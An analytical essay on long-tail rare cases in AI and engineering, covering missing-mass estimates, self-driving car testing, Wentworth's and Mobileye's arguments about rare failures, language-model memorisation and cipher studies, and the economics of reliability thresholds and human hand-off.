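A car that meets one surprise per million miles would meet 1,000 in a billion miles. If β were 1.25, its engineers would have to extend the test to 32 billion miles to cut the missing mass from 27% to about 14%. If the frequencies were geometric, the missing mass would already be tiny after a billion miles, and doubling the test to 2 billion would halve it.

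Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives a short proof of the Zipf result and reports that researchers on debugging, assembly and repair work had found the same formula independently. Their agreement is a reason to trust the mathematics, but it can't show that the surprises in any particular job follow a Zipf distribution. Novikov acknowledges that in the model a learner has either mastered a type or not, and nothing learned from one type helps with another. The model also assumes that one encounter is enough to master a type, although learning from noisy examples is slower.

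Engineers can roughly estimate β from their own records. Ben-Hamou and colleagues describe a result showing that, if the frequencies follow a power law, the share of observed types that have appeared only once tends towards 1/β. So β is about 2 if half of the observed types have appeared only once, and about 1.25 if 80% have. Engineers can then use the table to forecast how much more testing would help.

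The forecast can be badly wrong if the power law doesn't hold. In the long-list car's case, the types are equally common, and halving the missing mass would take about 70 times as much testing, or 70 billion miles. But 990 of the 995 types in its records would have appeared once, which suggests a β of about 1.005, and a Zipf distribution with that β would make progress practically impossible. We couldn't tell the two distributions apart from the records of the first billion miles.

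### Choosing which cases to test

Engineers can stage rare situations on a test track or in a simulator rather than wait for them to occur at their natural rate. Novikov works out how much this could help.

Novikov's example has four types, which make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the cases in use. If a learner trains on 20 examples in those proportions, the missing mass (the share of cases in use whose type never appeared in training) averages 2.4%. If each example's type is instead picked at random with equal chances, the missing mass falls to 0.3%. With only two examples, it's better to favour the common types, and Novikov's best plan ignores the two rarest completely. Practising rare cases helps only once there is enough training to cover the common ones.

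*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses simulation to estimate the probability that a numerical measure of safety falls below a dangerous level. Accidents are so rare that ordinary random simulation would waste nearly all of its runs on uneventful driving. Rare-event methods make dangerous runs more common and then correct the estimate for this.

This could save a great many miles, but someone has to supply the simulator with a distribution of traffic conditions and other drivers' behaviour. Novikov's calculation similarly assumes that the trainer already knows all four types. Koopman likewise complains that test tracks and simulators only test things people have thought of. Choosing the cases deals with rare types that are known, but engineers still depend on road driving to reveal types that nobody has imagined.

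### The argument that repair can't work

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth drew a stronger conclusion in *What's Hard About Long Tails*. He gave two arguments that fixing problems as they come up can't deal with a job's long tail if most of the job's value or risk is there.

One is about an imaginary fire insurance company with revenue of $2.5 million a month. It pays out around $5 million about once a year and around $25 million about once a decade. In general, it pays around N million dollars about every N^1.5 months. Wentworth's answer for the company's expected profit in a random month is minus infinity. The company then starts preventing each kind of fire after it has happened once. Over a few decades this eliminates 95% of the fires, but by his account the expected profit is still minus infinity, because the expected loss came mainly from the rarest fires.

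The infinity depends on how one reads "every N^1.5 months". The natural reading is that this is the average time between claims of at least N million, so the chance of such a claim in a given month is N^(−1.5). If this holds from $1 million upwards, claims follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent 1.5, the same as for the machine whose failures cost $3,000 on average, but in millions instead of thousands. Claims therefore average $3 million a month, and the company can expect to lose $0.5 million a month, which it could fix by raising its prices.

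Prevention also works much better on this reading. If the company eliminates the smallest 95% of claims, average monthly claims fall from $3 million to about $1.1 million, and the company makes $1.4 million a month. The example still supports the weaker point that prevention can reduce the number of claims by more (95%) than it reduces the expected loss (63%).

Wentworth's average loss is infinite only if N^(−1.5) is a probability density, which is how he treats it in a mathematical note. The chance of a claim between N and N + 1 million dollars would then be about N^(−1.5), and the chance of a claim of at least N million would be 2/√N. The average would be infinite, as he writes, but claims of at least $25 million would come in 40% of months, far more often than the company's rate of about once a decade.

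Capping the insurer's losses at $10 billion makes its average claims finite on either reading, but the company still loses money on average. Several commenters had objected that no insurer can have infinite losses. One supposed that the worst possible event, in which every insured building burns down, would cost $10 billion, and concluded that the company would be profitable. With that cap, average monthly claims would be about $2.98 million on the natural reading and about $200 million or more on the density reading, against monthly revenue of $2.5 million.

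Wentworth's other argument is closer to Koopman's. Once engineers have fixed the simple problems in a self-driving car, he expects the remaining ones to come from interactions among about six parts of the system. With 100 parts, he counts 100^6, or 1 trillion, places where a problem could occur. Engineers could spend millions of hours fixing problems one at a time without making a visible difference.

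The figure of 100^6 is too high. It counts the same six parts once for every order they can be listed in, and it allows a part to appear more than once. There are 100!/(6!·94!), or about 1.2 billion, different sets of six parts. Order could matter in some failures, for instance if it makes a difference which sensor cuts out first, but Wentworth doesn't rely on that. His argument still holds, because nobody could fix 1.2 billion problems one at a time either.

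The more serious objection is that a count of possible failures doesn't show how often they happen. As one commenter put it, having many possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". Suppose each of the 1.2 billion sets causes a failure once per 10^18 miles. Together they would cause one failure per 840 million miles, which is rarer than Koopman's benchmark of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, so the engineers could leave them alone. If each of the same 1.2 billion sets caused a failure once per 10^15 miles, there would be one every 840,000 miles, and fixing them one at a time would be hopeless.

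The same commenter thought real failures looked much simpler, such as a car mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Wentworth replied that engineers with problems like that hadn't started on the long tail. He may be right, but then the failures people could observe at the time were not evidence for his six-part interactions.

In a later reply, Wentworth largely gave up the insurance argument as a description of ordinary long tails, though he made an exception for risks to humanity's survival. He agreed that losses are limited in practice and wrote that the trouble comes from the total frequency of many unrelated rare events, each causing a significant but limited loss. This version is much stronger because it needs no infinite averages, and it fits Koopman's long-list car. The argument now depends on the total frequency of these events, which could be high or low and has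 to be measured.

### What ordinary software shows

Another commenter pointed out that the big technology companies release software full of bugs and fix them as they appear, and that this has worked very well for them. Some theory supports this. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes that the failure rates of a program's faults fall geometrically, and cites engineering experience and a NASA study in support. If that assumption is right, doubling use roughly halves the remaining failure rate, which is the easiest case in the table.

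Bishop and colleagues also derived a limit on the failure rate that remains after a period of use, however the failure rates are distributed across faults. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes the result, which assumes that a program starts with N faults and that programmers fix each one perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. A fault with failure rate λ survives a period of use t with probability e^(−λt), so on average it adds λe^(−λt) to the failure rate afterwards. Frequent faults are probably gone by then, and very rare ones add little. A fault adds the most when λ = 1/t, and it then adds 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. The average remaining failure rate is therefore at most N/(et).

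So fixing problems one at a time eventually pushes the failure rate towards zero, as long as the list of faults is finite and the fixes work. How long this takes depends on N. After a billion miles, the bound guarantees the short-list car an average of at least 27 million miles between surprises. It guarantees the long-list car only 27,000 miles, which is worse than the car's million miles before any repairs. With a billion faults, the guarantee would be useless for any test a company could carry out.

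Wentworth replied that the technology companies' software isn't reliable and doesn't have to be. If even one in a hundred of their bugs killed someone, he wrote, lawsuits would have put them out of business. He added that people who build highly reliable software use exhaustive tests, formal specifications and proofs, and rarely start with a buggy program and fix it until the problems stop. The discussion then turned to thresholds, which determine whether a job can tolerate the failures that remain.

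He also described a case in which careful testing didn't help. In August 2012 somebody at Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader of American shares, accidentally connected part of the firm's testing system, a program that generated random orders, to the real market. The company fixed the problem after about 45 minutes, but by then the firm was ruined. Its tests couldn't have caught the mistake because they didn't cover the part of the operation where it happened.

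Repairs can also fail. Koopman's 2026 essay mentions a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that such failures are a particular weakness of systems that learn the whole job of driving from data, because engineers have no single rule to correct. Repairs can also introduce new faults. Both problems make progress slower than the rates in the table, which assume that every encounter leads to a permanent repair.

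### Fixes that cover many types

All these calculations assume that a fix for one type does nothing for the others. Wentworth relies on this when he writes that each rare problem is different and that patching one won't fix the rest. If the long-list car's 100,000 types fell into 100 groups of 1,000, and one fix handled a whole group, the car would be in the same position as the short-list car, and a billion miles would be plenty.

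Some safety measures work in roughly this way. Koopman's slides describe pairing a complicated driving program with a simple checker, which triggers a safe response whenever the vehicle is about to leave a region that engineers have defined as safe. The checker doesn't have to recognise the situation. Wentworth describes a similar backup in people, who habitually avoid hitting things, even things they can't identify. In his June 2018 post on Safe Autonomy, Koopman recommended using road data to identify whole classes of unusual situations, and giving cars a way to detect when they have met something unexpected.

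Rare failures may also be less separate than Wentworth assumes. A reader of Koopman's 2026 essay points out that in aviation, minor incidents outnumber serious accidents, often by several orders of magnitude. For every robotaxi that gets stuck in a flood, several have probably driven through shallower water without trouble. An engineer who studied those cases could fix the problem before the first car got stuck, even though the records of failures would not yet include a flood.

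How many other cases one fix corrects depends on the learner. The missing mass is the chance that a case will be new, and it equals the failure rate only for a system that fails at everything new.

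## Whether a system that learns from examples can handle rare cases

Some writers believe that systems that learn from examples fail at almost everything new, and that no realistic amount of data will change this. Others believe that such a system can handle an unfamiliar case by combining things it already knows. Each side is right about some cases. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from general knowledge, but a driver who has never seen an overturned trailer can still work out that they should avoid it.

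### The argument from outliers

In the Nautilus excerpt, Levesque describes a natural way to build an intelligent system. Engineers start with the most common cases, move on to slightly less common ones, and stop when the system handles, say, 99.9% of all cases. People learn to walk similarly, starting on firm floors and moving on to sand and ice. Levesque warns that the engineers may stop before they reach the rare events that matter.

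He illustrates this with a trillion numbers that average 100,000. Most are tiny, but 1,000 of them are around 100 trillion each and make up most of the total. Someone who samples the numbers at random gets an average of 100 after ten draws, about 1,000 after a thousand and about 10,000 after a million. The average then stays at 10,000 for so long that the sampler feels safe reporting it. Even after a billion draws, there is a 37% chance that none of the huge numbers has come up.

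This is a convincing example of how sampling can give a badly wrong average. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the first billion numbers contain no clue about the next, while real situations often do contain clues. Levesque looks to common sense to handle the rare cases that sampling misses.

In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus claims more broadly that neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, have always struggled with outliers and still do. In the 1990s he experimented with small three-layer networks, which could generalise slightly beyond their training examples but made systematic errors further away.

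Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that people form the past tense of irregular verbs by similarity, as with "sing" and "sang", and of regular verbs by a rule (add -ed). The rule works even for a verb nobody has heard before, as in Pinker's example "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". Marcus thinks driving also needs abstract rules, such as one against running into big things, and that neural networks have no good way of acquiring them. He cites a crash involving an overturned double trailer, which Koopman attributed to the car's system not having trained on pictures of one.

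Levesque is concerned with how often a case occurs, and Marcus with how far it is from the training examples. An overturned trailer is unusual in both respects, so we can't tell from the crash which one matters.

### Mobileye's derivation

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the most explicit mathematical version of the pessimistic argument. They imagine training data in which one common type of example makes up 90% of the data and a great many rare types share the other 10% according to a Zipf distribution. The common type has two equally correct answers, as at a fork where a driver may go either way, while each rare type has one. A small neural network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers after each example to make that example's answer more likely.

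A rare type with frequency p appears about pT times in T examples. Each time, the adjustment pushes the network in the same direction, so the signal grows in proportion to pT.

The common examples also keep changing the network. Even after it has learned that left and right are equally likely, each new example shows only one of them and moves the network slightly towards that answer. These changes cancel out on average, but they leave a random drift that grows with the square root of their number, T. If d numbers describe each example, only about 1/√d of each change affects what the network has learned about a given rare type, so the drift there grows as √(T/d).

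The network can learn the rare type only when the signal is at least about as large as the noise:

pT ≳ √(T/d), and therefore T ≳ 1/(d·p²)

If d is 1,000, a type that makes up one in a million examples takes about a billion examples to learn, in which it appears about 1,000 times. A type ten times as rare takes about 100 billion examples, in which it appears about 10,000 times. In the missing-mass calculation, one appearance was enough to learn a type.

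After T examples, the network has learned the types with frequencies above about 1/√(dT), and its error is roughly the total frequency of the others. Under a Zipf distribution, that total falls as

T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

The exponent is −1/4 if β is 2 and −0.1 if β is 1.25, half its value for the missing mass. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data if β is 2 and about 1,000 times as much if β is 1.25, compared with 4 times and 32 times for halving the missing mass.

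This is a rough argument about orders of magnitude, but the steps are reasonable within the model. It depends crucially on an assumption in the appendix, where Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give each rare type an arbitrary answer, which could come from a coin toss. Nothing the network learns about other types can then help it with a type it hasn't seen, and no other learner could do better than guess either.

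Real driving is rarely so arbitrary. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a skid, a flooded intersection and an unexpected obstacle as examples of rare situations, and a driver can partly work out what to do in all three from what happens on ordinary roads. They conjecture that deeper networks would scale even worse than their small one because noise would build up across the layers. But a deeper network might also share more of what it learns between types, which is impossible when the answers are arbitrary.

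### Checking the derivation against language models

Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion that collecting more data is not enough, and the essay ends by directing readers to a post about how the company gets around the problem. This is a good reason to check the evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The essay says that error in language models falls as T^(−α), with α below 0.1, and attributes this to the "Chinchilla law". At an exponent of 0.1, reducing the error a hundredfold would take 10^20 times as much data. Chinchilla is a language model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, introduced after training over 400 models of different sizes. They fitted this equation to the results:

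L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the amount of training text. The exponent for data is 0.28, not below 0.1. Reducing the last term a hundredfold would take about 14 million times as much data. The essay's figure is about 7 trillion times larger than that.

The essay's exponent matches the 0.095 that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported for data in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their formula has no floor, so its prediction error heads towards zero as the data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor of 1.69 because even a perfect model couldn't predict text with certainty. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports an exponent of about 0.1 in a fit that levels off, but for computing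 power instead of data. None of these exponents is for a failure rate, so we can't use them directly to predict how quickly a car would stop making mistakes.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe β = 2 as similar to natural language, but the standard value for words ranked by frequency is about 1. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that gradient descent scales worst with vocabulary size at that value. If β were 1, Mobileye's exponent would be zero, and more data would hardly help. Language models do improve with more data, so the formula can't describe them well if words are the case types.

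Slow improvement does not by itself show that arbitrary rare cases are the cause, because it can have other causes. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from two properties of text: how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as the context gets longer, and how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance. The prediction agreed with the learning curves of trained models without further fitting.

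The learning method matters too. Mobileye's derivation uses plain SGD, but Kaplan and colleagues mostly used Adam, which adapts the size of each adjustment, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with a variant of Adam. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, gradient descent learns rare classes more slowly than common ones, while a simple stand-in for Adam learns them all at the same rate. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon, a newer method, learned rare facts better than Adam did, while both did well on common ones.

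These results concern unequal frequencies, not noise from ambiguous answers, so they don't refute the derivation. But they suggest that part of the penalty for rarity comes from the learning method and could shrink as methods improve.

### Facts that nobody can work out

Some knowledge does fit Mobileye's assumption. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast spelling, which follows patterns, with birthdays, which don't. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training. The 20% figure is again the missing-mass estimate. *Innovation* (2026) restates the link between missing mass and false answers under somewhat different assumptions.

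A model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have discouraged this by relying on tests that give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". On these tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that doesn't.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much models depend on repetition. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts were rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a sample contained relevant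 information.

Models probably do worse on questions about rare facts because they see fewer relevant documents in training, rather than because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the background text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selection of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many documents.

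Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is nearly 6 million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. But when they gave a model the relevant paragraph from Wikipedia, its accuracy rose most on the rarest facts, and questions about them became easier than questions about common facts. The model had not learned the rare facts but could use them when they were supplied.

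A chatbot with a search engine therefore doesn't need to memorise every rare fact, though the search tool that Kandpal and colleagues tested was slightly worse at finding rare ones. Rare facts are still a problem. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey attempts to solve it and argue that the usual ways of evaluating models hide how they perform on rare facts.

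*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why a system may need to memorise examples that it will rarely use. Suppose a collection of 50,000 photographs contains one picture of a bird from directly below. The learner can't tell whether such pictures make up one in 50,000 of all photographs or one in a billion. Remembering the picture will probably help with future photographs in the first case, but almost certainly won't in the second. When frequencies have a long tail, the first case is common enough that a learner does best by remembering every example of which it has seen only one.

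Feldman gives an example with 50,000 types, 50,000 training examples and β = 1. About 17% of the training examples are then each the only one of their type, and a learner that ignores them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Like Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, Feldman is mainly interested in types that a learner can't predict until it has seen them, but in his model a single example of a type can be enough for the learner to predict it.

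In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training images. They counted an image as memorised if networks trained on it were much more likely to label it correctly than networks that weren't. About 32% of the images met their threshold. Leaving these images out of training lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for leaving out the same number of images at random.

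They also found 1,298 test images, about 2.6% of the test set, for which accuracy depended strongly on one particular training image. Remembering individual examples therefore helps, but for the great majority of test images no single training image made a large difference.

Later work has raised doubts about how far the theory extends. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether more typical data resemble the settings in which theorists have proved that memorisation is necessary. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation by how accurately a network reproduces random labels, and finds no correlation between this measure and Feldman and Zhang's scores. It concludes that their scores instead measure generalisation, meaning success on new cases. This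 is partly a dispute about words, because if remembering one photograph helps a network label similar ones, Feldman's explanation still holds whether we call that memorisation or generalisation.

### Rare combinations of familiar parts

A case is rare if it seldom comes up in the task domain. It is novel to a particular system if little of what the system has learned applies to it. A procession of vintage tractors is rare, but it isn't very novel to a system that knows about slow vehicles. If a city installed a new kind of traffic signal at every junction tomorrow, the signal would be very common but novel to every self-driving car there.

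Many rare cases are unusual combinations of familiar things. Suppose a learner adds three handwritten digits, and only 1% of digits are nines. Three nines appear together once in a million examples on average. In 10,000 examples, the learner will probably never see that combination, but it will see about 300 nines. If it has learned what a nine looks like and how to add, it should be able to add three nines as easily as three twos.

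Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, ran a similar experiment with images of three digits. Nines were the rarest digit in training, but every test image contained at least one, and most of the test combinations had never appeared in training. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results was still accurate, but one that processed all three digits as one image did much worse.

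They then added characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and showed each kind only once. Networks that processed the images separately could add up examples containing two of these characters, but only if they had memorised the training data. The network therefore had to remember each rare character before it could use it in a new combination.

Zhou and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. Suppose a test case combines t rare features, each of which appeared exactly once in training, and the training answers contain random noise with variance σ². The average squared error on such cases is at most about σ²t. This bound grows with the number of rare features but doesn't depend on how rare the combination is.

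This result is very different from Mobileye's because Mobileye's model assumes that knowing the answer to one rare case doesn't help the learner with another, whereas Zhou and colleagues' model assumes that a learner that knows the parts also knows every combination of them.

Driving probably lies somewhere in between. What an object on a road means can depend on the objects around it, whereas a nine adds nine to the total whatever digits are next to it. In Koopman's example, a construction worker has a hand on a stop sign's pole. A car could recognise the hand, the pole, the sign and the worker and still do the wrong thing if it doesn't know why construction workers hold signs.

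### When a simple rule covers every case

Some tasks have a rule that works however rare the case is. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves each one back. Someone who can decode a shift of 13 should have no trouble with a shift of 12, or with a message that makes no sense.

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on 11 tasks, most of which have simple rules. One task was to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of them when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. It sometimes replaced an unlikely word with a more likely one. In one message, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted".

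The frequency of the cipher mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common shifts on the internet, but under 3% of those with any other shift. Similarly, *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 was 21% worse at identifying false statements when the statements were improbable.

These results support Marcus, since GPT-4 did badly even though the rare cases required only a familiar rule. They also show that different kinds of rarity have different effects. Whether the input was common or rare made little difference in most of McCoy and colleagues' tasks. The exception was birthdays, where a rare input is a little-known person's name and nobody can deduce a birthday from a name.

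McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for an answer straight away. Working step by step helps, but *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that even then, GPT-4 did better when the cipher shift was common and when the answer was probable.

Models newer than GPT-4 have narrowed the gap. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable, so it did nearly as well on improbable sentences as GPT-4 had done on probable ones. On some rare tasks the gap practically disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%.

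But o1-preview used far more reasoning on the rare acronyms than on the common ones. The gap in accuracy also came back when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

Two papers from 2025 found similar weaknesses. In *CipherBank*, models generally decrypted familiar text, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than unfamiliar text about private information. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* used ciphers to build problems that models were unlikely to have memorised. GPT-4o correctly decoded "good deeds bring joy", but when it had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, it answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe", replacing a nonsense word with a real one.

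A model that can run computer code can easily avoid this problem, because a few lines of code will decode any message with any shift, and they work equally well whether or not the message makes sense. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding such a component. The code would supply the kind of symbolic rule that Marcus asks for, although a neural network could write it.

Marcus's claim is now too strong as a general statement about what AI systems can do, since in 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics whose solutions could not have been in their training data. Those successes are less reassuring about driving, because a system looking for a proof can fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that passes a check, while a car approaching an overturned trailer has only one attempt.

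## When rare failures decide what a system is worth

Two systems could face the same mix of common and rare cases and fail equally often, yet only one might be worth using, because some failures do much more harm than others. If a self-driving car misjudges an overturned trailer, someone may die, while a clumsy email from a chatbot wastes a minute of the user's time.

Suppose a system saves an amount b each time it does a job without a person watching, and each failure causes an average loss of L. At a failure rate of f, the system is worth using if f·L is less than b. Its reliability threshold, the failure rate below which it is worth using unsupervised, is therefore

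t = b/L

To use invented figures, suppose an email program saves $2 of typing per email, and a bad email costs $4 to fix. The program is worth using as long as fewer than half of its emails are bad. If a driverless car saves $10 of a driver's time per trip and a failure does $100,000 of damage on average, the car is worth using only if it fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000.

This formula doesn't include how often each type of case occurs. A long tail of rare types can make it harder to get the failure rate below the threshold, but it changes the threshold only if failures on those types cause unusually large losses. A heavy tail of losses does affect the threshold, because a few huge losses can account for most of L, and the owner may not have seen one yet.

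### One trip in a hundred

In *Value of the Long Tail*, Wentworth imagines a self-driving car that needs a human driver to step in and prevent an accident on one trip in 100. Wentworth guesses that this car would generate less than 10% of the economic value of a fully driverless one, and maybe less than 1%. Most of the value comes from removing the driver, which would give American workers back about an hour of commuting every weekday. Emergency braking, parking help and cruise control are worth far less.

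The guess depends on nobody knowing in advance which trip will need the driver. If the car could predict this before setting off, its owner could sleep through the other 99 trips and get nearly all of the value. The rare failures reduce the car's value so much because they are unpredictable as well as dangerous.

Wentworth had met a less dangerous version of the problem at a mortgage start-up. The company wanted to automate as much of the approval process as possible and expected software to handle at least 90% of approval conditions, weighted by how often they came up. That was right, but most loans still needed a person. No single oddity was very common, but most loans had at least one, such as income from alimony or a side job, a half-finished roof repair, or an ex-spouse on the title.

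Suppose each loan file has 20 conditions, and each condition independently has a 5% chance of being odd. The chance that all 20 are routine is 0.95^20, or 36%, so 64% of files contain at least one odd condition. In 1,000 files, software could handle about 19,000 of the 20,000 conditions, but about 640 files would still need a person.

| Chance that a condition is odd | Files with at least one odd condition |
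|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 10% |

To finish nine files in ten without help, the software would have to handle about 99.5% of conditions.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that odd conditions occur independently. If every file had either 20 odd conditions or none, only 5% of files would need a person, whereas all of them would if each had exactly one. Odd conditions probably cluster somewhat in practice, since a self-employed borrower may have several at once. A company therefore has to count the files that contain odd conditions to work out how many it could automate, because the share of conditions that are odd isn't enough.

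### When a person has to stay with each case

Wentworth's argument holds for a job only if the job still needs a person and that person gains little from looking after many cases at once. Jobs often meet the first condition, but Wentworth thinks the second fails more often than the first. Self-service checkouts, for example, regularly need a person, but one attendant can look after ten of them because a customer can wait a minute and the attendant can usually see what is wrong at a glance.

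A driver doesn't have that much time to react and avoid an accident. In the mortgage case, a delay wouldn't have hurt anyone, but the company wanted to offer instant approval, so it couldn't wait for a person to answer.

The mortgage company's requirements also depended on one another, particularly for borrowers close to the approval cutoff. For example, a borrower might need to document A, B or C unless D applied, while B might be an option only with E and without A. A person resolving one odd item therefore had to understand the whole application, which was most of the work.

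How much value this destroys depends on what the company is selling. Suppose a file takes five hours: three to understand the applicant's finances, and six minutes for each of the 20 conditions. If 5% of conditions are odd and software clears all the others, 36% of files need no human work. The rest need the full three hours plus six minutes per odd condition. The average falls from five hours to about two, which might delight a lender who only wanted to cut costs, but a lender who wanted to promise every applicant an instant answer could keep that promise for only about a third of them.

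### Ways around the odd case

A system that fails on rare cases can still be very useful if its owner can retry, review, refuse or hand over those cases.

Retrying works best when failures are easy to spot and do no harm. If a system fails 1% of the time and its attempts fail independently, two in a row will fail only 0.01% of the time. According to *Tail Scale*, a post about delays in computer services, this gain disappears if both attempts wait on the same bottleneck.

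A system may well fail on the same rare case types each time it tries them. In the bicycle repair shop, the machine botched 100 of the 200 rare jobs. If each attempt has an even chance of success, retrying the failed jobs would leave about 50 failures. But if the machine can't do those types of repair, it will botch the same 100 bicycles again.

Reviewing a machine's work saves a lot of time only when checking the work is much quicker than doing it. Suppose a translator takes 30 minutes to translate a letter and three minutes to check a machine's translation, and has to redo the 10% of letters the machine gets wrong. The translator then spends an average of six minutes per letter. If checking took 25 minutes, the average would be 28 minutes, and the machine would save only two minutes per letter. Mortgage files may be closer to the second case, since a reviewer also needs to understand the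 whole application.

A company that refuses odd cases loses only their business. A lender, for example, can turn away anyone with an ex-spouse on the title. Casado and Bornstein recommend something similar, restricting what users can enter in the first place. They mention that LinkedIn supposedly had 17,000 entities related to IBM until it introduced auto-complete. Refusal isn't an option for a car already on the motorway, which has to deal with the trailer ahead.

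Handing over only the odd part of a job keeps that business. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, an essay about AI's uneven abilities, models a job as a set of tasks whose results multiply together. If an employer can cheaply give each task to whoever does it better, the best possible output is

Π max(q_H, q_AI)

Here q_H and q_AI are how well a person and an AI system do each task, and Π means we multiply over all the tasks. Suppose a job has three tasks. A person succeeds at each 90% of the time, while an AI system succeeds 99%, 99% and 50% of the time. The person alone completes the whole job 73% of the time and the AI system alone 49%. If the AI system does the first two tasks and the person does the third, they complete the job 88% of the time.

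Many jobs don't divide so neatly. If the second and third tasks have to go to the same worker, the best arrangement gives both to the person, and the success rate falls to 80%. The mortgage problem is similar, because nobody could deal with one item without understanding the others. Coey expects employers to reorganise jobs to make them easier to divide, because the gains could be large, so jobs that are hard to hand over now may become easier to hand over later.

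Someone also has to notice that a case is odd, which is why Coey points out that an AI system that can predict when a person would do better is valuable. The people who take over may also get worse at it. A commenter on Wentworth's post mentioned claims that people who step in only occasionally get too little practice to do it well, especially in rare, high-stakes situations.

### What the tail costs to serve

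Rare cases can be expensive even when the system gets them right. Casado and Bornstein argued this in 2020, from the point of view of investors asking why AI companies earned lower profit margins than ordinary software companies. If every query takes the same amount of work and most queries are rare, most of the work goes into the tail, where each query brings in relatively little. They reported anecdotal evidence that AI applications cost three to five times as much to develop as typical software.

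They also warned that the economics could get worse as a company grew, because developers may eventually need ten times as much data to make a system that feels twice as good. They called this relationship exponential, but it looks more like a power law. If "twice as good" means half as many failures, the relationship corresponds to a Zipf distribution with β of about 1.43 in the missing-mass calculation.

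Even in 2020 a long tail didn't always mean low margins. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare told Casado and Bornstein about a system for detecting bots, or automated visitors to websites. The engineers found they could sort hundreds of kinds of bot into six or seven categories and train one model for each. The system ran on a large part of the internet at margins like those of ordinary software.

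Casado and Bornstein's least accurate prediction was that chatbots would be expensive to serve if users' questions varied widely. They knew about GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and thought such models were promising, but noted that few companies used them heavily and that many applications still needed customer-specific work. General models have since made much of that work unnecessary, and OpenAI now serves over a billion users without building a separate model for each. A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its own products may still have to do some customer-specific work.

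Their claim about profits is harder to judge. A company can have a billion users and lose money on every answer, so the growth of chatbots doesn't show that AI companies now earn the margins of ordinary software companies.

### A long delay without a power law

In the comments on Wentworth's later post, *What's Hard About Long Tails*, the reader who had brought up the big technology companies' buggy software proposed a different explanation for why some products take so long. The comment refers back to a position on testing and reversibility that resembles one the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah took in the Alignment Newsletter, so the reader was probably Shah.

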